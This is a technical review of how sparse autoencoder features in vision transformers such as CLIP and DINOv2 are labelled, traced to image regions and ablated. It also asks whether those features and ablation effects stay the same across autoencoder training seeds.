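Researchers usually name a feature after the images or patches on which it is most active, but in a vision transformer this can produce the wrong name. For example, removing a feature might make a classifier mislabel rabbits, and the patches on which that feature is most active might all show grass. The ablation would establish that the classifier depends on the feature, but concluding that the classifier recognises rabbits partly by grass would also require evidence that grass is what activates the feature.

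### How information about an object reaches the background

Attention adds information from other tokens to each patch's token. Leaving out the learned weights, the update for patch $i$ is

$$h_i' = h_i + a_{iC}\,h_C + \sum_j a_{ij}\,h_j$$

where $h_C$ is the class token and the attention weights $a$ add up to 1. Suppose a feature fires when a token holds more than 3 units of some "rabbit" direction. A grass patch has none and the class token has 10. If the grass patch gives the class token a weight of 0.4, it gains 4 units, and the rabbit feature fires on grass.

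Weights of this size do occur. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, ran DINOv2 on 100 photographs and selected the background patches that get more attention from the class token in the last layer than any object patch does. In layer 15, these patches gave the class token an average attention weight of about 0.40. A few layers later they became outlier tokens, which are unusually large. Many of Ro and colleagues' global features fire on outlier tokens in CLIP.

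When Ma and colleagues stopped all patches from attending to the class token, the average length of these tokens fell from 523 to 124, while the average for ordinary background tokens fell only from 54 to 49. The class token therefore supplies much of what makes these tokens unusual. They were still more than twice as long as ordinary background tokens, so patches probably also receive some of this from one another. The experiment did not measure which SAE features fire on these tokens.

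### Tracing a feature back to the image

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, looked for the part of the image that makes a feature fire, wherever the firing happens. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), has three steps:

1. Find the token on which the feature is most active in an image, and take that activation as the output to explain.
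2. Work backwards through the SAE's encoder and the transformer's layers with AttnLRP, a method that divides each value among the inputs that produced it, including those that arrived through attention.
3. Read off a score for each patch of the original image. The high-scoring patches are the feature's "effective receptive field".

Han and colleagues applied this method to SAEs trained on every layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. A "roaring face" feature needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Their main example, a feature they call "Despair", is most active on a patch of bare floor, so a label based on that patch would be "floor". However, the traced evidence is a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and they report that the feature fires only when such pills appear together with a frowning face.

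To test the tracing, the researchers started from a blank image, inserted patches of the original in order of their AttnLRP scores, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. They compared this with inserting the patches where the feature is most active. The traced patches restored the activation much faster across the layers. AttnLRP also outperformed three other ways of scoring the patches, including integrated gradients. Tracing gave a modest improvement even for features that are active on the same patches that drive them.

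The insertion test shows that the traced patches are sufficient to switch a feature on, but not that they are necessary. Erasing the pills from the photograph could show whether "Despair" would switch off without them. The insertion test also doesn't confirm the label, since pills and a frown would fit "illness" as well as "despair".

Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by eye and counted those whose strongest patches lay away from their evidence. They found few before layer 9, all of which fired only on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 22%. The first 100 features are probably broader than most, because these were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested groups of features, and the first group has to reconstruct the activation by itself.

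### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

Fel and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in DINOv2. Their SAE has 32,000 features, of which about 8 are active on each token. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features by the linear formula described earlier fires across the picture except on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" features. These features stop firing when the animal is removed from the picture, whereas an ordinary background feature would keep firing.

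They confirmed this with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records what happens to the output. For each map they ran the encoder 8,000 times with different masks $m$ and averaged the feature's activation $z$ over the runs in which location $i$ stayed visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\,z(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\,\big]$$

Suppose the masks hide a rabbit half of the time and, independently, the grass half of the time. A feature that activates at 6 whenever the rabbit is visible scores 6 for the rabbit and 3 for the grass. A feature that responds only to the grass gets the reverse, and one that activates only when both are visible scores 3 for each. Fel and colleagues consistently found the highest scores on the animal.

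A standard heatmap colours the patches where a feature fires, so for an Elsewhere feature it would cover the grass and leave the rabbit blank. Since the feature also ranks among the most important for "rabbit", a reader would conclude that the classifier relies on the background and might expect it to fail on a rabbit indoors. But if the rabbit drives the feature, the feature could fire just as well on the carpet around an indoor rabbit.

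The high ranking is less surprising given that the classifier uses the average over all patches, together with the class token. If a rabbit covers 40 of 256 patches, a feature with an activation of 1 on each of the other 216 contributes 0.84 to the average, while a feature with the same activation only on the rabbit contributes 0.16. Evidence spread over the background therefore gets more weight, and Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading it also protects the prediction when something hides part of the object.

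They interpret the features as a learned negation, "not the object, but the object exists". The masking supports "the object exists" better than "not the object". Because so few features are active per token, stronger features for fur and ears may displace these ones on the rabbit's own patches. They would then be inactive there because of the SAE, not DINOv2. Comparing their values on those patches before and after the SAE discards the weaker features would show which is responsible.

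### Similar top images

Running thousands of masks for every feature is impractical, so researchers also use automatic scores of interpretability, such as the monosemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. With $\tilde a_n$ the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ the similarity of two images according to another encoder, the weighted average is

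$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of their total weight, but it can't have produced the published scores. For a feature that fires fully on only 10 of 1,000 images, all koalas with a pairwise similarity of 0.9, the weighted average is 0.9, while the printed formula gives 0.00008. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00, which only the weighted average could reach on such varied images.

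Their user study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each asking which of two sets of 16 images was more focused. The majority agreed with the score in 55.7% of cases when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and in 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

The score therefore measures how similar the images in a set look to people. Sixteen photographs of rabbits on grass would score well whether the feature responds to the rabbit, the grass or the shape of the ears. Nobody in the study named a feature or checked whether a name was accurate.

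### Predicting activations from a label

Chiaburu and colleagues test the label itself, by asking whether it predicts where the feature fires. They adapted an automated interpretability score that researchers already used for language models:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and let LLaVA, a model that describes images, write a caption for every cell.
2. Take the ten images on which the feature is most active. Give Gemma, a language model, the captions and activations for five of them and ask what the feature responds to.
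3. Give Gemma this label and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 cells.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations, which is the feature's score.

The evaluation covered all 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three encoders and three image collections, with 200 features selected in each. The mean score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. For one SAE, shuffling the captions lowered the mean score from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma's predictions depended on the content of the images.

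In a small user study, 16 people gave usable answers for two features, one for branches and one for water. They labeled each feature and then marked where they expected it to fire. Across the 14 images in which the feature was active, the accuracy of people's predictions correlated with that of Gemma's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so images that were hard for Gemma tended to be hard for people. Two features are too few to show that the score ranks features as people would.

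Chiaburu and colleagues then compared seven measures across the 27 combinations, including reconstruction quality, the monosemanticity score and their own. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and none of these involved the monosemanticity score or the automated score. Two of the three went in an unexpected direction. For example, SAEs with fewer active features had more directions that were nearly identical, although under the theory behind SAEs, sparse activations and nearly perpendicular directions should go together. The 27 combinations come from only three SAE designs, so these correlations may largely reflect differences between the designs.

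The disagreement between the monosemanticity score and the automated score may also be partly an artefact of the formula Chiaburu and colleagues used, which divides by the number of pairs and so penalises any feature that fires on few images. The design with the fewest active features generally had the highest automated scores, but its monosemanticity scores were between 0.0004 and 0.015. The same formula could explain why DINOv2's original units scored slightly higher than the SAE features (0.060 against 0.050 in the last layer), the reverse of what Pach and colleagues found. The monosemanticity score also depends on the image collection. For every encoder and design, it was highest on the collection that contains only birds, where any two images look alike. The comparison would be worth repeating with the weighted average.

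A wrong label can still get a high automated score. In one published example, Gemma labeled a DINOv2 feature "green vegetation" and the label scored 0.76, although the feature's activation was 6 out of 10 on a cell of cloudy sky, 5 on a grassy field and 3 on a bird's wing. "The surroundings of the bird" would fit those cells at least as well. The label "grass" would also correctly predict an Elsewhere feature's activation on most of its top images if the rabbits in them sit on lawns. The label would be wrong only on random images that show grass without a rabbit, and five random images may include none.

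### Changing one property of the image

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with existing human labels for images, and then edited the images. They used CUB, which contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, which contains everyday scenes annotated with 80 kinds of object. They trained four SAE designs, with between 128 and 4,096 features, on the final class token of CLIP and of DINOv2.

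For each attribute, they first looked for the feature that fires on the right images. The measure of fit was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the feature's images that have the attribute) and recall (the share of the attribute's images on which the feature fires):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose 100 images contain a sports ball, and a feature fires on 80 images, of which 60 contain one. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67. An SAE may split one attribute across several features, so Klotz and colleagues also matched attributes with groups of up to three features. These groups matched the attributes better than single features did. A linear probe on the encoder's output did better still, so the encoders held more information about the attributes than the matched features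 captured.

A feature can match a label well merely because the labelled thing often appears alongside what drives the feature. The four top images for one feature matched with "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. A group of features matched with "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general, including those with orange on the underside.

The editing test can expose such mistakes. With an image generator, Klotz and colleagues produced 2,933 pairs of bird images that differ in one attribute and 2,534 pairs of scenes that differ in one removed object. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change, from off (0) to on (1), in the features matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the same for the removed one. The alignment score is

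$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If an edit changes a bird's plain breast to a striped one, the "striped" features should switch on and the "plain" features should switch off, for a score of 1 − (−1) = 2. For scenes, the maximum is 1 because the edits only remove objects. A feature that responds to tennis would stay on when the ball is removed from an image of a match, so it would score 0 even if its F1 score were high.

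The matching and alignment scores both fell clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, which is a more serious problem for it than its disagreement with other metrics.

Across SAE designs and sizes, the matching and alignment scores were positively correlated on the birds, but on the scenes the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features. For TopK SAEs on CLIP's bird images, the match with the annotations generally improved as dictionaries grew, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature that fires on the right photographs may therefore fail to respond to the property itself. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show how well a single feature's F1 score predicts its response to the edits.

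The edits are imperfect. People rechecked a sample of bird pairs that an automatic filter had passed and rejected 10.7%. Features matched to unedited attributes also switched on or off in 21% of cases on birds and 12% on scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this drift low, but it means that either the features respond to more than their matched attributes or the edits change more than the intended ones.

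### Combining evidence for the effect and the label

Renaming a feature doesn't change the result of ablating it, and even a perfect label doesn't mean the classifier uses the feature. If 80% of a set of features affect the prediction and 70% have correct labels, the share with both could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so multiplying the two rates doesn't reliably give the overlap. If the rates come from different sets of features, they constrain the overlap even less. The features that matter most could easily have the worst labels, as the high rank of the Elsewhere features suggests.

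Most studies provide evidence of either what drives a feature or what effect it has, but not both. Han et al., Chiaburu et al. and Klotz et al. tested what activates a feature or what its label predicts, but did not remove features to see whether a class changed. Lim et al. removed features but did not test what activates them or what their labels predict. Fel et al. come closest to providing both kinds of evidence for the same features. They use the importance formula to measure a feature's effect and the masks to show what drives it, but they illustrate this for only a few classes.

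Sharma's aircraft experiment also measured both sides for eight features. But blurring a region hid everything in it, so the experiment couldn't show whether a "landing gear" feature responds to the landing gear or to whatever surrounds it. Sharma concludes that the features only partly match the parts people would name.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) combines labelling with ablation in DINOv2, but the labels come from captions of the nine patches that activate each feature most. These captions are especially unreliable for outlier tokens, because much of the information in those tokens comes from elsewhere in the image. The paper measures how ablation changes patch tokens and attention, but not how it changes the predicted class.

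*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), a later framework from the CaFE group, draws one token from each image, with a probability proportional to the token's contribution to the classifier's output, and traces it back to the pixels that influenced it. This yields 50,000 labelled tokens per layer. A named feature on such a token would still need its own ablation to show that it affects the output, because the token may act through its other features.

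## Whether the effect survives retraining the autoencoder

An ablation study usually relies on one trained SAE, and a new seed can produce an SAE with different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features differ in language models. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights, and paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by decoder directions and matching by encoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of them. Two SAEs with 32,000 features on Pythia 160M shared 42%, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the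 others. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature may not recur when the SAE is retrained.

An ablation result is still a fact about the encoder. If subtracting a vector from CLIP's tokens lowers the zebra score, it does so whichever SAE supplied the vector. But the SAE's training seed can affect the conclusion a researcher draws. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for stripes, while another splits the same evidence among three. Removing the single feature may change the label even if removing any one of the three does not. A researcher using the first SAE would then report that CLIP needs its stripes feature, while one using the second would report that it needs no particular feature.

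### Comparing two ablations

Li tested this directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test removes a feature, separately removes its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compares the two changes in the encoder's output. The output here is every token that the encoder returns after its last layer. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the output error is

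$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

with both sums taken over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the two changes may differ by at most half the size of the first. A match that produces the same change at half strength has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes. A match that never fires has an error of 1.

In each setting, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each, and matched each sampled feature to one in each of the other four SAEs. This gave 640 features and 2,560 pairs.

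| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Features that pass in all four other SAEs | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (58%) |

As a control, Li matched the sampled features into SAEs whose directions stayed random throughout training, and none of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed. Li also shuffled the matches among trained features, and none of those 4,608 pairs passed. The exact limit of 0.25 matters little, since doubling it to 0.5 raises the share at DINOv2 layer 6 only to 16%.

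The pass rate depends heavily on the SAE as well as the encoder. In a preliminary setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, 41% of pairs passed. Halving the number of features raised this to 70%. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap between SAEs with more features or more active features per token. The dictionaries in the CLIP experiments described earlier are up to 16 times larger than Li's smallest, so fewer of their features may survive retraining, although differences in training data make this comparison uncertain.

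Features that carry over to one SAE tend to carry over to the others too. If each feature at DINOv2 layer 6 had an independent 12% chance of passing in each of the other four SAEs, it would pass in all four about once in 5,000 cases. Li would then have expected no such features among 640, but found 50. A researcher can therefore find reproducible features by training a few more SAEs. At layer 6, the features that passed in all four other SAEs also reconstructed more of the activations' variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size, and this held in all five SAEs. With half-sized dictionaries, it held in only one of five.

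### Why similar directions are not enough

Two features can point the same way but fire on different patches, or on the same patches at different strengths. Let $z$ and $z'$ list the activations of the two features over all tokens, and let $d$ and $d'$ be their directions, each of length 1. The features add $z_t d$ and $z'_t d'$ to token $t$, so the total squared difference between their contributions is

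$$\sum_t \|z'_t d' - z_t d\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \|z'\|^2 - 2\,(z \cdot z')(d \cdot d')$$

Dividing by $\|z\|^2$ gives the error at the edited layer, before any later layer has run:

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the activations, and $r = \|z'\|/\|z\|$ compares their strengths. All three have to be near 1 for the error to be small:

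| Directions ($c$) | Activations ($\rho$) | Strength ($r$) | Layer error | At most 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.48 | no |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.35 | no |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.60 | no |

For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7, the usual cut-off for calling features the same, cannot reach that error at the edited layer even if their activations agree perfectly.

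Li's results at the output fit this closely. At DINOv2 layer 6, 512 pairs had similarities above 0.7 for both their directions and their encoder weights, but 208 of them still failed. Li also copied an SAE, keeping every direction but shuffling the encoder weights that determine when each feature fires. None of the resulting 640 pairs passed, even though the directions in each pair were identical.

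The layer error wrongly predicted the full test's result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. It is also about 100 times faster to compute at DINOv2 layer 6, because it doesn't require running the later layers. Those layers can occasionally make the prediction wrong, though. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a fresh set of images.

A shared name doesn't guarantee that a pair of features will pass, either. Li tried to name features after the objects outlined in the photographs, but could name fewer than one in ten. Both features had names in only 30 of the failing pairs, and in 29 of those the names matched.

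### From output vectors to classes

Li trained each SAE for about 80 epochs on only 4,000 photographs, or about a million tokens for DINOv2. Paulo and Belrose used eight billion tokens for their Pythia SAEs and found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds. More varied data might therefore raise Li's pass rates. But Li used ReLU SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK SAEs. Many studies of vision encoders use TopK, so their features could be less reproducible than Li's.

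The test also compares output vectors and not class decisions. When Li repeated it using only the vector that a classifier would normally read, the pass rates hardly changed, at 13% to 69%. But a pass doesn't guarantee the same effect on a class, and a failure doesn't rule it out. Suppose the output has two coordinates and only the second affects the zebra score. Removing a feature changes the output by (10, 1):

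| Change from removing the match | Output error | Result | Effect on the zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −1) | 0.04 | pass | opposite |
| (0, 1) | 0.99 | fail | the same |

Training a linear probe on the output and comparing the changes in class scores for the same pairs would settle how often this happens.

Edit strength also complicates comparisons between edits other than complete removal. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the language models Gemma and Llama, scaling two edits to the same size lost 11 of 175 changes of answer, while scaling them to the same overall effect on the output lost none.

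### Random directions as a baseline

If the choice of directions hardly mattered, SAEs with random directions should do as well as trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, by freezing parts of the SAE at their random starting values and training the rest. One version fixed the directions completely, another let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more, and a third fixed the encoder weights. These are the results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma:

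| | Variance explained | Concept probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near their start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test is the closest to ablation. It replaces some of the features active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The SAE whose directions stayed near their random initialization did as well on this test as the fully trained SAE, and nearly as well on an automated interpretability score (0.88 against 0.90).

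The paper's conclusion that its baselines match trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. No single baseline matched them on every measure, and the one with completely fixed directions was clearly worse at editing. Across all the models and designs, full training was significantly better at editing in 20 of 30 comparisons. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ along any useful direction perpendicular to the start. That leaves a lot of room for learning, so such a direction is not nearly random. The results do show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that training has found the model's own features.

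The paper's comparison on CLIP covers only the images that activate features, so it doesn't show how random directions would perform in a class ablation. Li's random SAEs don't show this either, because removing some of their features might still damage a class even though they contain no copies of the trained features. The masking experiments on CLIP would be a good way to test this. If 50 features per class from an SAE with fixed random directions preserved as much accuracy as 50 trained ones, we would learn little about the trained dictionary from the concentration of class evidence in a few features.

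### One concept split over several features

A standard SAE processes each image patch separately, which creates a problem specific to vision. Its loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches of an image leaves the loss unchanged. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this amounts to assuming that neighbouring patches contain unrelated concepts. In DINOv2, however, a patch's true neighbours predict its activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image do. The loss does not reward using the same features across a region, so the SAE may use one feature for some patches of a lawn and other features for the rest, leaving holes in each feature's map.

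Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's feature activations into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble that of its neighbours, and a local part for edges and small objects. Among other terms, the loss gains a penalty for differences between neighbouring patches $i$ and $j$:

$$\frac{\mu}{2} \sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\|s_i - s_j\|^2$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ specify which patches are neighbours, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. On artificial data with known concepts, the penalty improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, it produced features that covered regions more completely and matched concepts better, but fine detail was reconstructed somewhat less accurately.

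Fragmentation makes single-feature ablation understate a concept's importance. Suppose a zebra's stripes cover 60 patches, and one SAE splits them into two features, one for the upper 30 patches and one for the lower 30. If the zebra score falls by 1 for every 10 patches that lose their stripes, removing either feature lowers the score by 3, and removing both lowers it by 6. If the zebra score leads the next class by 4, the label changes only when both features are removed.

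It can also make an ablation fail Li's test. Suppose an SAE from another seed splits the same stripes into a front half and a rear half, and all four features point in the same direction and fire equally strongly. The upper and front features each cover 30 patches and share 15 of them, so $\rho = 0.5$ and the layer error is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Yet removing both features from either SAE deletes the same stripes.

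Li tested for a simpler kind of splitting by replacing the match with up to eight features of the second SAE. This hardly helped, adding no passes at DINOv2 layer 6, one at SigLIP layer 11 and five in the half-sized dictionaries. Fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features added between 41 and 62 passes. So a failed match is rarely a single feature that the other SAE has divided into pieces. But these replacements could not have repaired the zebra example, because no combination of "front" and "rear" isolates the upper half. Detecting that kind of split requires removing a group of features from both SAEs.

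### Concepts as regions

The features could also vary between seeds because directions are the wrong description of what the encoder represents. Fel and colleagues propose an alternative for DINOv2, the Minkowski representation hypothesis. In this picture, a token combines several mixtures of typical examples, or archetypes. It might be mostly "rabbit" among animals, mostly "brown" among colours and mostly "fluffy" among textures:

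$$x = \sum_g \sum_j w_{gj}\, a_{gj}, \qquad w_{gj} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_{gj} = 1 \text{ for each group } g$$

Here $a_{gj}$ is archetype $j$ of group $g$. The possible mixtures within a group fill a bounded region with the archetypes at its corners, and a concept corresponds to the part of the region near a corner. This is somewhat plausible because each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together.

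Fel and colleagues also found signs of structure that sparse, nearly perpendicular directions would not predict. The features that matter for a task resemble one another more than random ones do, and the tokens of an image form a smooth, connected set with few dimensions, even after subtracting information about position. These observations fit the hypothesis but don't establish it, since other kinds of curved or dense structure could also produce them.

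If the hypothesis is right, subtracting a direction can move a token outside the region that represents animals. Let that region be a triangle with corners at rabbit (4, 1), fox (1, 4) and cat (4, 4). A token that is 80% rabbit and 20% fox lies at (3.4, 1.6). Subtracting the rabbit part, 0.8 × (4, 1), leaves (0.2, 0.8), which is far outside the triangle because the coordinates of every point in it add up to at least 5. The result is neither a different animal nor a generic one, and later layers may respond to its unusual position as well as to the missing rabbit. Moving the token to the fox corner would change the animal without leaving the region. Replacing values with those from other images should therefore be safer than setting them to zero, provided the researcher replaces the whole mixture and not a single feature.

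Regions could also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. A token at the centre of a square lies halfway between either pair of opposite corners, so one SAE can reconstruct it perfectly from one pair and another SAE from the other pair. Removing a corner that the first SAE uses changes the token in that SAE but not in the second, where the corresponding feature is inactive.

Existing ablation results would still hold. If removing a direction from DINOv2's tokens changes the label, the classifier was sensitive to that change. But it would be harder to defend the usual interpretation that the removal deletes one concept and leaves the others unchanged.

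### Starting from the same place

One response is to make SAEs more stable, as Fel, Lubana and others proposed for vision models in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). Ordinary SAEs can put their dictionary directions anywhere, but this method restricts each direction to a weighted average of real activations, or in practice of cluster centres. The paper reports that its dictionaries agree better between runs, and Fel and colleagues used the method for their 32,000-feature SAE on DINOv2.

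Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the agreement to something simpler. Runs of an archetypal SAE normally start with identical dictionaries, because each run takes its initial directions from the same cluster centres. They repeated the authors' own example, which uses DINOv2 activations for photographs of rabbits, and measured the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the matched directions of two runs:

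| | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

An ordinary SAE with a shared start was more stable than the archetypal one, so the restriction did not produce the stability. In Pythia 160M, two archetypal SAEs with different random starts became more similar during training, but more slowly than ordinary SAEs did. The vision test covers one class of images and one choice of settings, so the restriction might still help for other classes or settings.

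Starting SAE runs from the same dictionary has practical uses, such as letting two research groups study the same features, but agreement between those runs is not independent evidence that the features belong to the encoder. The DINOv2 dictionary's "Elsewhere" features would be more convincing if they also appeared in SAEs initialized independently.

### Subspaces and groups that recur

The strongest defence of SAEs is that the features that change between seeds may matter least. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged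 the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

Stability also distinguished real structure from noise better than interpretability did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across seeds, but automated descriptions of the features could still score well.

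Together, the unstable features covered a part of the activation space with relatively few dimensions, and the part found in one run closely matched that found in the others. The SAEs seem to find the same subspace but represent it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane, and SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run but those 20 only about a quarter of the time. If a vision encoder stores related textures in such a plane, the effect of removing one direction will depend on the seed, but the effect of removing the whole plane will not.

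SAE features can be made more stable without a shared initialization. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs and built new SAEs from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, these SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. Changing the SAE design can also help. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs.

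All of this evidence comes from a language model and uses a looser criterion than Li's. A similarity of 0.7 is too low for two ablations to match at the edited layer, so some of the "stable" features would probably fail the output test.

For vision encoders, the best sign that groups of features carry over between SAEs is Joseph and colleagues' experiment on misleading hair colour in CLIP, where suppressing features at layer 7 helped with all five SAEs. They selected the features anew in each SAE using the same rule, so the result didn't depend on individual features having counterparts in other SAEs. Researchers could repeat the masking of class-typical features in the same way, by training several SAEs from different seeds and making a new list of features for each class in each SAE.
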